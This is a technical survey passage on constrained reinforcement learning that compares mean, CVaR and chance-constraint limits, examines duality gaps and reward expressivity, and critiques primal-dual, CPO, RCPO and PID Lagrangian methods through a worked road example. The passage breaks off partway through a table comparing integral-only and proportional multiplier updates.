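Suppose costs are never negative and the limits all use the same threshold d. If D ≤ d in every run, the CVaR limit holds, because the average over the worst 5% of runs is also at most d. The CVaR limit implies the mean limit, because the average over all runs cannot exceed the average over the worst ones. It also implies VaR_α(D) ≤ d, which is the chance constraint P(D > d) ≤ 1 − α, because the value at risk never exceeds the CVaR.

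None of these implications works in reverse. A 1% chance of 5,000 damage satisfies a chance constraint with d = 0 and δ = 5%, but has a mean of 50 and a CVaR of 1,000. A chance constraint limits the mean only if the cost has a known maximum M, in which case the mean is at most (1 − δ)d + δM.

A mean limit can still guarantee something about probabilities at a higher threshold, by Markov's inequality. Runs with D ≥ d contribute at least d × P(D ≥ d) to the mean, and the other runs contribute at least 0, so

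P(D ≥ d) ≤ E[D]/d.

Keeping the mean at or below δd is enough to keep the probability of reaching d at or below δ. Geibel credits this conversion to Dolgov and Durfee. In the road example, a 5% limit on damage of 50 or more becomes a mean limit of 2.5, which allows p = 0.5, as the chance constraint does. The two limits match only because every trip causes either 0 or 50 damage. If every trip instead caused exactly 2 units of wear, the bound on the probability of reaching 30 would be 2/30 = 6.7%. A designer using this bound with a 5% limit would reject the policy even though its damage never comes near 30.

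Information about the variance gives a better bound in such cases. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses Cantelli's inequality, by which P(D ≥ d) ≤ δ holds whenever

μ + σ √(1/δ − 1) ≤ d,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of D. For δ = 5%, the square root is about 4.36. The policy with constant wear has σ = 0, so its left side is 2 and it passes easily. For the original road at p = 0.5, the left side is 2.5 + 4.36 × 10.9 = 50, so the bound is exact there too. The price of the improvement is a larger state. Estimating the variance requires the mean of D², and a new cost c raises the square of the running total y by 2yc + c². The agent must therefore track y, as well as the current discount factor if costs are discounted.

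A mean limit also puts a ceiling on CVaR. Setting the reserve to 0 in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives

CVaR_α(D) ≤ E[D]/(1 − α).

At the 95% level, a mean limit of 2 guarantees a CVaR of at most 40, which the road agent reaches. A designer who wants a CVaR of at most 20 can set a mean limit of 1. But if the accidents were frequent and small, with a 50% chance of 10 damage, that mean limit would allow p only up to 0.2, while a CVaR limit of 20 would allow p = 1.

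Wachi and colleagues study conversions of a stronger kind, in which two formulations permit exactly the same policies. They catalogue seven formulations. Some conversions are immediate: a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states is a mean limit in which each visit costs 1. Others turn a limit on the total into a limit at each step, using the remaining budget

ηₕ = γ⁻ʰ (ξ − Σ γⁱ cᵢ),

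where ξ is the original budget and the sum covers the steps before h. Since costs are never negative, the total stays within ξ exactly when cₕ ≤ ηₕ at every step. (The survey's own lemma stops the sum of costs one step too early.) For limits that must hold with certainty, this is a practical conversion, because an agent that includes η in its state always knows the current threshold.

The survey also claims that the conversion works for mean limits if E[cₕ] ≤ E[ηₕ] is required at each step. But E[ηₕ] is an average over all the runs of a policy, so it changes with the policy and the designer can't set it in advance. Suppose the mean damage over two trips must be at most 2. The threshold for the second day is 0 if the agent takes the short road with probability 0.4 on the first day, and 2 if it takes the long road. Any fixed schedule that guarantees the total, such as 1 per day, forbids some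 policies that the original limit allows.

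## Do a limit and a price choose the same policy?

Papers on constrained reinforcement learning often treat a limit on a cost and a price on it as interchangeable. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the usual reasoning, which is that a CMDP has no duality gap, so it is equivalent to its Lagrangian form and seems no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning apart from finding the right multiplier. Their monitoring agent shows that this reasoning is incomplete even for expected costs. For CVaR, the first step fails because there can be a duality gap.

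Half of the claim holds for any measure of cost. Suppose a policy π maximises J − λC for some price λ ≥ 0, and the designer then sets the limit at C(π), the cost that π happens to have. For any other policy π′ within that limit,

J(π′) ≤ J(π) + λ(C(π′) − C(π)) ≤ J(π).

The first inequality holds because π maximises J − λC, and the second because C(π′) is at most C(π). So π is also a best policy under that limit. The argument holds for any definition of C, including a mean, a CVaR or a worst case. The converse, that every limit has a matching price, depends on which combinations of reward and cost the agent can attain.

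### Expected costs: a price for every limit

Each policy corresponds to a point on a graph with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. For the road agent, the points form a straight line from (0, 6) to (5, 10). In general they form a convex set, so every point on the line segment between two attainable points is also attainable. This is because the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of the run to choose which of the two policies to follow throughout, which makes its expected cost and reward weighted averages of those of the two policies.

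Let v(d) be the highest expected reward attainable with an expected cost of at most d. Because the set is convex, v is concave: each further unit of permitted cost adds no more reward than the one before. At any point on a concave curve, one can draw a straight line that touches the curve there and never runs below it. If that line has slope λ at the limit d, then every policy satisfies

J(π) ≤ v(d) + λ(C(π) − d), or J(π) − λC(π) ≤ v(d) − λd.

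The best policy under the limit attains equality, so it maximises J − λC, and λ is the matching price. If the limit does not bind, the price is zero. With finitely many states and actions, a finite price exists for every limit that some policy can meet. In infinite problems, the curve may be vertical at the lowest attainable cost, in which case no finite price exists there. This is one reason theorems often assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy have a cost strictly below the limit.

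Whether a price alone can single out the best policy under a limit depends on where the limit falls. If we add a middle road with a reward of 9 and a mean damage of 2, the upper edge of the set runs from (0, 6) to (2, 9) to (5, 10), with slopes of 1.5 and 1/3. Under a limit of 2, the agent should take the middle road, and any price strictly between 1/3 and 1.5 makes that its only optimal choice. Under a limit of 3, it should mix the middle and short roads. Only a price of 1/3 makes this mixture optimal, but at that price the two roads and all their mixtures tie, as all policies do at 0.8 in the original problem. A finite problem has finitely many corners, so a limit chosen without regard to them will usually fall between two.

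The argument holds only if the agent can choose its road by a coin toss. If the middle road earned only 7, an agent that can randomise would never need it, because mixing the other two roads earns 7.6 with the same mean damage. An agent that cannot randomise should take the middle road under a limit of 2. But no price would make it do so, because the middle road beats the long one only at prices below 0.5 and the short one only at prices above 1.

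### CVaR: limits without a price

Now suppose the designer limits the CVaR of damage to 20. The best policy on the original two roads is p = 0.2, with a mean reward of 6.8. To find a matching price, subtract m times the CVaR from the mean reward:

| Price per unit of CVaR, m | Score at p = 0 | Score at p = 0.2 | Score at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.06 | 6 | 5.6 | 7 |
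| 0.08 | 6 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 6 | 4.4 | 4 |

The score at p = 0.2 is 6.8 − 20m. This is below the long road's score of 6 when m exceeds 0.04, and below the short road's score of 10 − 50m when m is less than about 0.107. Together these ranges cover every price, so p = 0.2 always scores lower than at least one of the two deterministic policies. With expected costs it can tie for first place, but here it never does.

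The Lagrangian adds back 20m for the permitted CVaR, so its maximum is the larger of 6 + 20m for the long road and 10 − 30m for the short one. This maximum is smallest at m = 0.08, where both equal 7.6. The reward at the best price is therefore overestimated as 7.6, when the true optimum is 6.8, which leaves a duality gap of 0.8. The gap grows with the limit, to almost 2 for limits just below 50, and is zero at 50, where the agent may always take the short road.

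The agent would earn the predicted 7.6 if the CVaR of a mixture of policies were the weighted average of their CVaRs. Taking the short road with probability 0.4 would then give a CVaR of 0.4 × 50 = 20. The true CVaR is 40, because the harmless trips on the long road mostly fall outside the worst 5% and so do little to lower the average within it.

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) gives the general reason. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, CVaR is a minimum over reserves c. For a fixed c, the expression being minimized is an expectation, so it is linear in the outcome probabilities. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so the CVaR of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate CVaRs, and often more. The CVaR of the road damage is concave in p, rising until p reaches 0.5 and then staying at 50.

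They add that this concavity helps prove that deterministic policies are good enough in risk-averse MDPs. The mean reward of a mixture is linear in the mixing probability, so subtracting a concave penalty leaves a convex function, which is highest at one end of its range. An agent with a CVaR penalty in its objective therefore gains nothing by randomising between policies, but an agent under a CVaR limit may need to randomise, as the case p = 0.2 shows.

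### Two meanings of convex

This result can surprise readers who know CVaR from finance, where convexity is one of its main advantages. That convexity applies to mixtures of outcomes. Suppose two drivers each take the short road with probability 0.4, independently, and share any damage equally. Alone, each has a CVaR of 40. Sharing lowers it to 25.8, half the CVaR of their total damage, because a single accident now leaves each driver with only 25 in damage. Choosing a road by coin toss mixes probabilities instead, so an accident still causes 50 in damage and only its frequency changes.

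*Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) gives the two properties separate names and warns that they can conflict. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) proves that optimized certainty equivalents, which include CVaR, are convex in the first sense and concave in the second. Portfolio optimisation relies on the first sense, but a policy changes probabilities, so whether a limit has a price depends on the second.

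*A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that value at risk (VaR) is neither convex nor concave under mixing. A limit of 0 on the VaR of damage allows p up to 0.5. Any price on VaR above 0.04 makes p = 0.5 the only optimal policy, because the agent takes the short road as often as it can without VaR jumping to 50. The same limit can be written as a chance constraint that caps the accident probability at 5%. The matching price is then 40 per unit of probability, and every policy ties at that price. Two constraints can therefore permit exactly the same policies even though pricing them makes different policies optimal.

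So the gap depends on which quantity is priced, and rewriting the constraint may remove it. In the road example, a CVaR limit of 20 permits the same policies as a mean-damage limit of 1, which has a price of 0.8 and no gap. In larger problems, a CVaR limit can't be translated this simply, but fixing the reserve c has a similar effect.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) make use of this in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. They prove that for each fixed reserve the problem has no duality gap if Slater's condition holds. With c = 0 on the road, the constraint is 100p ≤ 20. At a price of 0.04, the Lagrangian equals 6.8, the true optimum, for every p. The gap appears only if the agent may choose a new reserve after seeing the price, because it can then switch to c = 50 and always take the short road. Lee and colleagues therefore put the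 search for the reserve outside the search for the price. Every p still ties at 6.8, so even the right reserve and price do not single out p = 0.2.

Lee and colleagues' result covers a different CVaR from the one in most of this literature. They apply it to the rewards and costs of single steps, weighted by the occupancy measure, whereas Chow and colleagues apply it to the total of a run. The two are the same in the road example because it has only one step. In longer problems, an agent that loses a little at every step can build up a large total loss without any single bad step. Lee and colleagues also state that earlier work on whole-run risk, including Chow and colleagues', did not establish a meaningful relation between the constrained problem and the Lagrangian that its algorithms optimise.

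Gaps can also arise with expected costs if the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities and requires the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which one transition probability lies in a range. As in the road example with a price on CVaR, one of two extreme policies is optimal at any given price, and the return calculated from the best price is higher than any permitted policy earns. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

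### Can a better reward express the task?

Putting a price on a cost, as in r − λc, is only one way to build a reward. A designer could instead assign any number to each state and action, and that reward might succeed where r − λc fails. Such a reward is called Markov because it depends only on the current step, not the history.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies, which use the same action everywhere, must also be optimal.

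A limit can produce exactly this task. Suppose the road agent makes one trip on each of two days, and its total mean damage may be at most 5. The two best deterministic policies take the short road on only one day, either the first or the second, and each earns 16. Any Markov reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to take the short road twice, for a mean damage of 10. A reward can still favour one of the two, for example by being higher for the short road on the first day and for the long road on the second. A designer who would accept either policy can therefore get one from an ordinary reward, but has to work out the solution before writing the reward.

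Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward, or report that none exists, when the environment is finite and known. They also tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of many settings, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward. Random tasks may not resemble what designers want, however. The study also considers only deterministic policies, so its results don't directly apply to mixtures such as p = 0.4.

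Another of their theorems matters when designers do not know the environment. It shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. Prices in the road example have the same weakness, because halving the accident rate doubles the matching price from 0.8 to 1.6.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the right order. They argue that the ranking of suboptimal policies matters because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. They also note that every stationary deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward, so a test that only required making one chosen policy optimal would exclude none of these policies.

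Under the strict test, they prove that if any Markov reward expresses a task with several objectives, then some fixed linear weighting of those objectives does too. They apply this to a ranking close to that of a CMDP, in which policies that meet a threshold on one objective rank above those that miss it. Policies that meet the threshold are ordered by a second objective, and those that miss it are ordered by how close they come. No Markov reward gives this ranking except in trivial cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets. In the road example, a policy's rank rises with p up to the limit of 0.4 and then drops. Under any Markov reward, the expected total is linear in p, so it cannot rise and then drop.

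Skalse and Abate suggest, as an intuition for such results, that the best policy may need memory, which a Markov reward never requires. This does not explain the case of a limit on expected cost, where a stationary policy is always enough but may need to randomise.

Their second main theorem concerns risk-sensitive objectives. If two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. No Markov reward can therefore turn the return into its exponential, logarithmic or quadratic utility. This counts against the idea that a designer could make an agent cautious just by adjusting the reward of each step. So the reward hypothesis, read as a claim about fixed rewards on the original states, fails for many risk-sensitive objectives as well as for limits.

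The theorem has a large exception, which Skalse and Abate acknowledge. The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that can't occur in a given environment. If the environment is shaped like a tree, so that each state reveals the whole history, a designer can set the final reward so that the total is any function of the original return. Adding the running total of rewards to the state has the same effect, and the methods described earlier use this to optimise expected utilities. Skalse and Abate object that a reward built for one tree requires detailed knowledge of the environment and may fail in another. This objection is fair for a reward worked out by hand for every branch, but weaker for a running total, which the agent can compute in any environment where it observes its rewards.

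They also report a comparison by Miura (2022), who defines a task as a set of good policies and a set of bad ones. A CMDP expresses the task if all the good policies and none of the bad ones are feasible, while a reward must make all the good ones and none of the bad ones optimal. Miura proves that CMDPs can express strictly more tasks. In the road example, a reward can make only p = 0, only p = 1, or every policy optimal, but a damage limit can separate all policies up to p = 0.4 from the rest. The comparison somewhat favours limits, because being feasible is a weaker property than being optimal.

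### A reward that changes during training

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) accept that no fixed reward is sufficient, so they let the reward change. They study problems in which the agent minimises a convex function f of its occupancy measure. CMDPs are one case. Another is exploration, where the agent should spread its time as evenly as possible and there may be no optimal deterministic policy.

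Their method rests on a property of convex functions. Any such function (under a mild continuity condition) is the highest of all the straight lines or planes that lie below it:

f(ν) = max over λ of { λ·ν − f*(λ) },

where λ has one entry for each state-action pair, λ·ν is the average of these entries under the occupancy measure ν, and f*(λ) is a constant that places the plane at the right height. Minimising f is then a game between two players. One picks λ to make the expression large, and the other picks a policy to make it small. For a fixed λ, the second player faces an ordinary MDP with the reward −λ, so any standard algorithm can take its part.

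When the limit on mean damage is 2, the first player only needs to set the price of damage. Suppose the price starts at 0.85 and changes after each round by 0.1 times the amount by which the mean damage exceeds the limit. The second player takes the long road at 0.85, and the price falls to 0.65. It then takes the short road, and the price rises to 0.95. The price then moves to 0.75, 1.05 and back to 0.85, and the cycle repeats. The second player takes the short road in two of every five rounds, which is the optimal proportion of 0.4, although it never uses the policy p = 0.4.

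Zahavy and colleagues prove that the average of the occupancy measures approaches the optimum. The error is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets, where regret is how much worse a player did than the best single choice in hindsight. With suitable algorithms, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. In estimating how much data this requires, they assume that the first player knows each policy's occupancy measure, which a real system would have to estimate. The guarantee does not cover the last round's policy, a limitation discussed in a later section.

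Convexity is essential here too. For a function that is not convex, Zahavy and colleagues get only lower and upper bounds on the best value. If the two players used a price to enforce a limit of 20 on CVaR, the agent would again alternate between the two roads and take the short one 40% of the time. Over the rounds, the CVaR would average 20, as required, and the reward would average 7.6. But an agent that picked one of these rounds at random and followed its policy would have a CVaR of 40, twice the limit.

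Defenders of reward can therefore still claim that methods for ordinary MDPs are sufficient as components, at least for convex problems. Szepesvári makes a similar point in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, supporting research on single-objective problems because their solutions can be reused inside methods for harder ones. Defenders of limits can reply that the changing reward does not replace the limit. In the road game, the price changes according to how far the damage is from 2, so the designer has to specify that limit before the first round.

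## How gradient methods enforce a limit

When the linear programme for a CMDP cannot be solved, the agent has to learn from samples, and the right weight on cost is unknown when training begins. Some methods adjust the weight as training proceeds, some recompute it at every step, and others add a penalty or barrier that depends on how close the cost is to the limit.

### The primal-dual scheme

A primal-dual method updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together. Vivek Borkar published an actor-critic algorithm of this type for CMDPs in 2005, and Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out the general scheme. Each round has three steps:

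1. Run the current policy and estimate its mean return J and mean cost C, with their gradients.
2. Update the policy: θ ← θ + η ∇[J(θ) − λC(θ)].
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + κ(C(θ) − d)).

The Lagrange multiplier λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit d and falls while the cost is below it. The update projects negative values of λ to 0, because a negative multiplier would reward damage. The starting policy does not have to satisfy the limit.

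The proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. If the multiplier's step size κ is much smaller than the policy's step size η, the multiplier stays almost constant while the policy settles, so one can analyse the two updates separately. Formally, both step sizes must shrink over time, and the ratio κ/η must go to zero. Each step size must also have an infinite sum, so that training cannot stall before it converges, and a finite sum of squares, so that sampling noise averages out.

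Chow and colleagues state that the standard argument also requires the point where the fast variable settles to depend continuously on the slow one. The road example violates this condition, because the policy jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 as the Lagrange multiplier passes 0.8.

If the multiplier rises slowly, the agent can also violate the limit for a long time. Suppose the road agent starts at p = 0 and λ = 0, with a damage limit of 2, η = 0.05 and κ = 0.001, and adjusts p directly. The agent reaches p = 1 in about five rounds. λ then rises by only 0.003 per round, so it takes about 270 rounds to reach 0.8, and the mean damage is 5 in nearly all of those rounds.

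When the multiplier updates faster, at κ = 0.1, the agent overshoots instead. By round 6, p is 0.97 and the multiplier has just passed 0.8. The multiplier keeps rising while damage exceeds the limit, reaching 1.61 in round 10 and driving p back to 0 by round 14. After that, p swings between 0 and about 0.8 without settling. The average over a full swing is about right, although few of the individual policies are.

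The cost estimate in step 1 should come from the current policy, which is difficult for algorithms that reuse old experience. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that frequent multiplier updates on a large store of samples, many from earlier policies, caused significant overshoot. The designer has to compromise, because estimating the cost from a single new sample would be very noisy and freezing the policy to collect more samples would waste data.

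### Updates for CVaR and chance constraints

Chow and colleagues extend the scheme to limits on tails. For a CVaR limit β at level α, the agent adjusts the policy, the multiplier and the reserve ν from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. In each round it generates N runs. Let Gᵢ be the return of run i, Dᵢ its total cost and uᵢ the gradient of the log-probability of its actions. Written for rewards instead of the paper's costs, the updates are

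ν ← ν − ζ₃ λ [1 − (share of runs with Dᵢ ≥ ν)/(1 − α)]

θ ← θ + ζ₂ × average of [Gᵢ − λ max(Dᵢ − ν, 0)/(1 − α)] uᵢ

λ ← λ + ζ₁ [ν + average of max(Dᵢ − ν, 0)/(1 − α) − β],

where ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ are step sizes. At the 95% level, the first update raises ν if more than 5% of runs cost at least ν and lowers it if fewer do, so ν moves towards the value at risk. The second makes the actions in a run more probable if its return was high, and less probable if its cost exceeded the reserve. The third raises the price if the estimated CVaR is above the limit.

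The algorithm updates the reserve fastest and the multiplier slowest, and it keeps each variable within a set range. If the multiplier settles at the upper limit of its range, the algorithm doubles that limit and continues.

Once ν is near the value at risk, only about one run in twenty has a cost above ν, and that cost is weighted by 20λ. The other runs carry no information about how bad the tail is, so the method needs a lot of data.

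A chance constraint P(D ≥ d) ≤ δ needs no reserve. The bracket in the policy update becomes Gᵢ − λ if the run's cost reaches d and Gᵢ otherwise. The multiplier λ changes by ζ₁ times the difference between the share of such runs and δ. The jump at d doesn't prevent taking gradients, because the method differentiates the probabilities of the runs, not their costs.

Chow and colleagues also give actor-critic versions, in which a critic learns values for states that include the remaining reserve. The critic is the fastest of the four components being updated. One version updates ν only at the end of a run. Another updates it at every step by estimating how the critic's prediction would change if ν were slightly higher or lower.

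Chow and colleagues claim that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy. They assume, among other things, that the length of runs is bounded, that the policy varies smoothly with θ, and that some policy lies strictly within the limit. Training can start from any θ in the permitted range, feasible or not. The actor-critic proof also assumes that samples come from the discounted occupancy measure, but an agent that just follows its policy visits later states more often than that measure implies. They leave this gap to future work.

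An earlier paper by Chow and Ghavamzadeh, *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014), contained the three main updates, for a problem in which the same cost was both minimised and limited. They contrast their work with a policy gradient method for CVaR by Aviv Tamar and others, which had a biased estimate of the value at risk and no convergence proof.

### The stopping and advertising experiments

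In the first experiment of Chow and colleagues, a buyer must buy a good within 20 steps. The price starts at 1 and at each step either doubles, with probability 0.65, or halves. Waiting costs 0.1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.95. The buyer aims to minimise the mean total cost subject to either a 95% CVaR of at most 3 or a probability of at most 5% that the cost reaches 3. Chow and colleagues set N to 500,000 and tested each trained policy on 10,000 new runs.

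| Method | Limit | Mean cost | Standard deviation | VaR (95%) | CVaR (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.177 | 1.065 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 1.997 | 0.060 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient | chance | 1.994 | 0.121 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic | none | 1.113 | 0.607 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, ν updated at every step | CVaR | 1.326 | 0.322 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
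| Actor-critic, ν updated after each run | CVaR | 1.343 | 0.346 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic | chance | 1.817 | 0.753 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

Every constrained policy meets its own limit. However, the actor-critic policy with a chance constraint has a higher CVaR than the one with no constraint. This can happen because a chance constraint limits only the probability of a large loss, not its size.

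The CVaR-constrained policies also stay well below their limit. The policy gradient version has a CVaR of 2 against a limit of 3, and its mean cost is 70% higher than without a limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this gap to local optimality and note that other experiments have shown the same problem. Their explanation fits the update rule. While CVaR is below the limit, the multiplier falls in every round, and once it reaches zero the policy update depends only on the mean cost. If training has converged, the policy must therefore be a stationary point for mean cost alone, even though a policy with a much lower mean cost exists.

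One suggested remedy is to combine the cautious policy with the risk-neutral one so that the mixture meets the limit exactly, on the grounds that CVaR is convex. But if the agent chooses between the two policies at random, CVaR is concave in the mixing probability, so linear interpolation would understate the risk. The remedy can still work if the designer measures the CVaR of each mixture directly.

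The printed set-up includes a "maximum cost threshold" of 5, which raises a doubt about all these figures. If this caps the price, buying immediately costs exactly 1 with no risk, which would beat every policy in the table. Either the paper misstates a parameter or all seven training runs missed a very simple policy.

The second experiment used a simulator of online advertising, trained on data from a large company's website. At each of 15 steps, the agent sees 31 numbers that describe a customer, chooses one of four classes of advertisement and earns 1 if the customer clicks. It maximises the mean discounted number of clicks, and the average over the worst 5% of customers must be at least 0.12. With N set to 1,000,000, the CVaR limit raised this average from 0.037 to 0.126 for the policy gradient method and from 0 to 0.137 for actor-critic. Mean clicks fell from 0.396 to 0.287 for policy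 gradient and from 0.581 to 0.253 for actor-critic.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the description. Even a click at the last step counts for 0.98¹⁴ = 0.75, so a mean of 0.287 implies that at most 38% of customers ever click. If a visit without a click earns nothing, the worst 5% of customers all have a total of 0, so their average cannot be 0.126. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for the claim that the method protects the worst-served customers. Both tables report variation between runs of a trained policy, which does not measure how much the result would change if training were repeated.

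### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that primal-dual methods guarantee a feasible policy only once training converges, by which time a robot may already have damaged itself. Their algorithm, CPO, aims to ensure that no policy during training exceeds the limit by much. It solves a small constrained problem in each round instead of carrying a multiplier over from the previous one.

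The problem uses advantages. The advantage A(s, a) of an action is the extra return the agent can expect from taking a in state s instead of following its current policy there. A_C(s, a) is the same for cost. From the current policy πₖ, CPO looks for the policy π that will

maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

The actions in these expectations come from π, but the states come from the current policy, so the agent already has samples of them. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions of actions differ. The last condition defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to πₖ for the estimates to be reliable. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that the estimated return has the same value and gradient as the true return at πₖ, so errors appear only as the policy moves away from πₖ.

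A neural network has too many parameters to solve even this problem exactly. CPO therefore replaces the objective and cost by straight-line approximations and the KL divergence by a quadratic one. With x for the change in parameters, it maximises g·x subject to

(C(πₖ) − d) + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where g and b are the gradients of the estimated return and cost, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. This problem is convex, and its dual has only one variable per cost limit plus one for the trust region. After solving it, CPO shortens the step if necessary until the sample estimates satisfy the original constraints.

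If the current policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region appears feasible, CPO ignores reward and takes the recovery step

x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b,

which lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows.

In the road example with a limit of 2, CPO starting from p = 0.3 raises p to 0.4 and stops. From p = 0.9, it takes recovery steps until a single step can meet the limit. It doesn't circle around the optimum as the primal-dual agent does, because it recomputes the multiplier from the current cost at each step.

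Achiam and colleagues prove that if πₖ₊₁ solves the problem with the trust region exactly, then

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. On a single road trip γ is 0 and the extra term vanishes. But for γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, for example, it is 1,400ε. An ε of only 0.1 would permit a cost 140 above the limit. The bound therefore explains why small steps are safer, but an operator could not rely on it as a safety margin.

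In their abstract, Achiam and colleagues claim "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which matches the bound. They later claim constraint satisfaction throughout training, which is true only of a more cautious update that penalises every change in the policy. That update requires a feasible starting policy and takes very small steps when γ is close to 1, so they do not use it in practice. CPO itself can start from an infeasible policy, but the bound does not limit how many recovery steps it needs.

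The CPO experiments used simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a narrower safe zone. In the other, it collected apples while avoiding bombs. The experiments used 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other robots, and the primal-dual baseline used the same trust-region policy steps as CPO. CPO held the cost close to the limit, while the baseline often overcorrected or undercorrected. With the ant in the circle task, the baseline kept the cost near the limit until the robot learned to run, at about iteration 350. The cost then spiked before the Lagrange multiplier could adjust.

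In most of these tests, Achiam and colleagues limited the true cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. The estimate gives an earlier warning and builds in a margin. Without it, CPO came close to satisfying the limit on the true cost but exceeded it somewhat more. Fixed penalties did much worse on the ant robot. With a coefficient of 1 it incurred very high costs, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

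### Reward-constrained policy optimisation

CPO handles limits on discounted totals. Tessler and colleagues designed RCPO to also handle limits on averages and probabilities, for which a critic has no simple recursion to learn from. RCPO trains the actor and the critic on the penalised reward r − λc, where c is a per-step cost that correlates with the real constraint, but it updates the multiplier λ using direct estimates of the real constraint. The critic learns fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier.

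Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability one to a fixed point that satisfies the limit, but they do not claim that this policy is the best feasible one. The proof assumes that every local minimum of the discounted cost c is feasible, so that a large enough weight on this cost will lead to a feasible policy from any starting point. For a robot with a limit on torque (the twisting force of its motors), it would be enough if gradient descent could always reach the policy that applies no torque. If the assumption fails, reducing the discounted cost may not lead to a feasible policy. Tessler and colleagues suggest instead estimating the gradient of the real constraint directly from whole runs, although these estimates are noisier than the critic's. If the real constraint itself has infeasible local minima, training may end at one of them. They say that one can then treat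 the constraint only as a regulariser, a penalty that discourages violations without ruling them out.

In the main RCPO experiment, six simulated robots had to move forward with an average torque below 25%. The table compares RCPO with the best result that met the limit using a fixed coefficient of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 or 100.

| Robot | RCPO torque | RCPO reward | Best fixed coefficient within the limit | Its reward |
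|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24% | 72.7 | 100 | 11.7 |
| Walker | 25.2% | 591.6 | 0 | 3,364.1 |
| Hopper | 26% | 1,138.5 | 0.1 | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | none | – |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,031.5 | 0.1 | 1,012.2 |

RCPO removed the need to search for a penalty coefficient, and the difference on HalfCheetah was very large. But it slightly exceeded the limit on three of the six robots. On Walker, an agent with no penalty met the limit and earned almost six times as much reward as RCPO. The grid of four coefficients was also coarse, with nothing between 0.1 and 100. The results include no measure of spread across training runs, so small differences, such as the one on Ant, mean little.

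### PID control of the multiplier

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces the overshoot of primal-dual methods to the multiplier update. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, and control engineers call updating it this way integral control. A thermostat that worked this way would keep heating a warm room until the excess warmth had offset the earlier cold.

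Engineers usually add a term proportional to the current error and one that depends on its rate of change, which gives PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control. If Δ = C − d is the current violation, the new update is

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂),

where ∂ is the increase in cost since the last round, or 0 if the cost fell. The derivative term can raise the price before the cost reaches the limit. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the ordinary multiplier update. The integral is still necessary because at the limit Δ is zero, so a proportional term alone would set the price to zero there.

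For very small steps, the road agent with integral control behaves like a weight on a spring without friction. The rate of change of p is proportional to 4 − 5λ, and that of λ to 5p − 2, so p accelerates towards 0.4 and then overshoots it. The proportional term acts like friction, adding a force against the direction of motion. The table compares the earlier run (K_I = 0.1) with one that adds K_P = 0.4.

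| Round | p, integral only | λ, integral only | p, with proportional term | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
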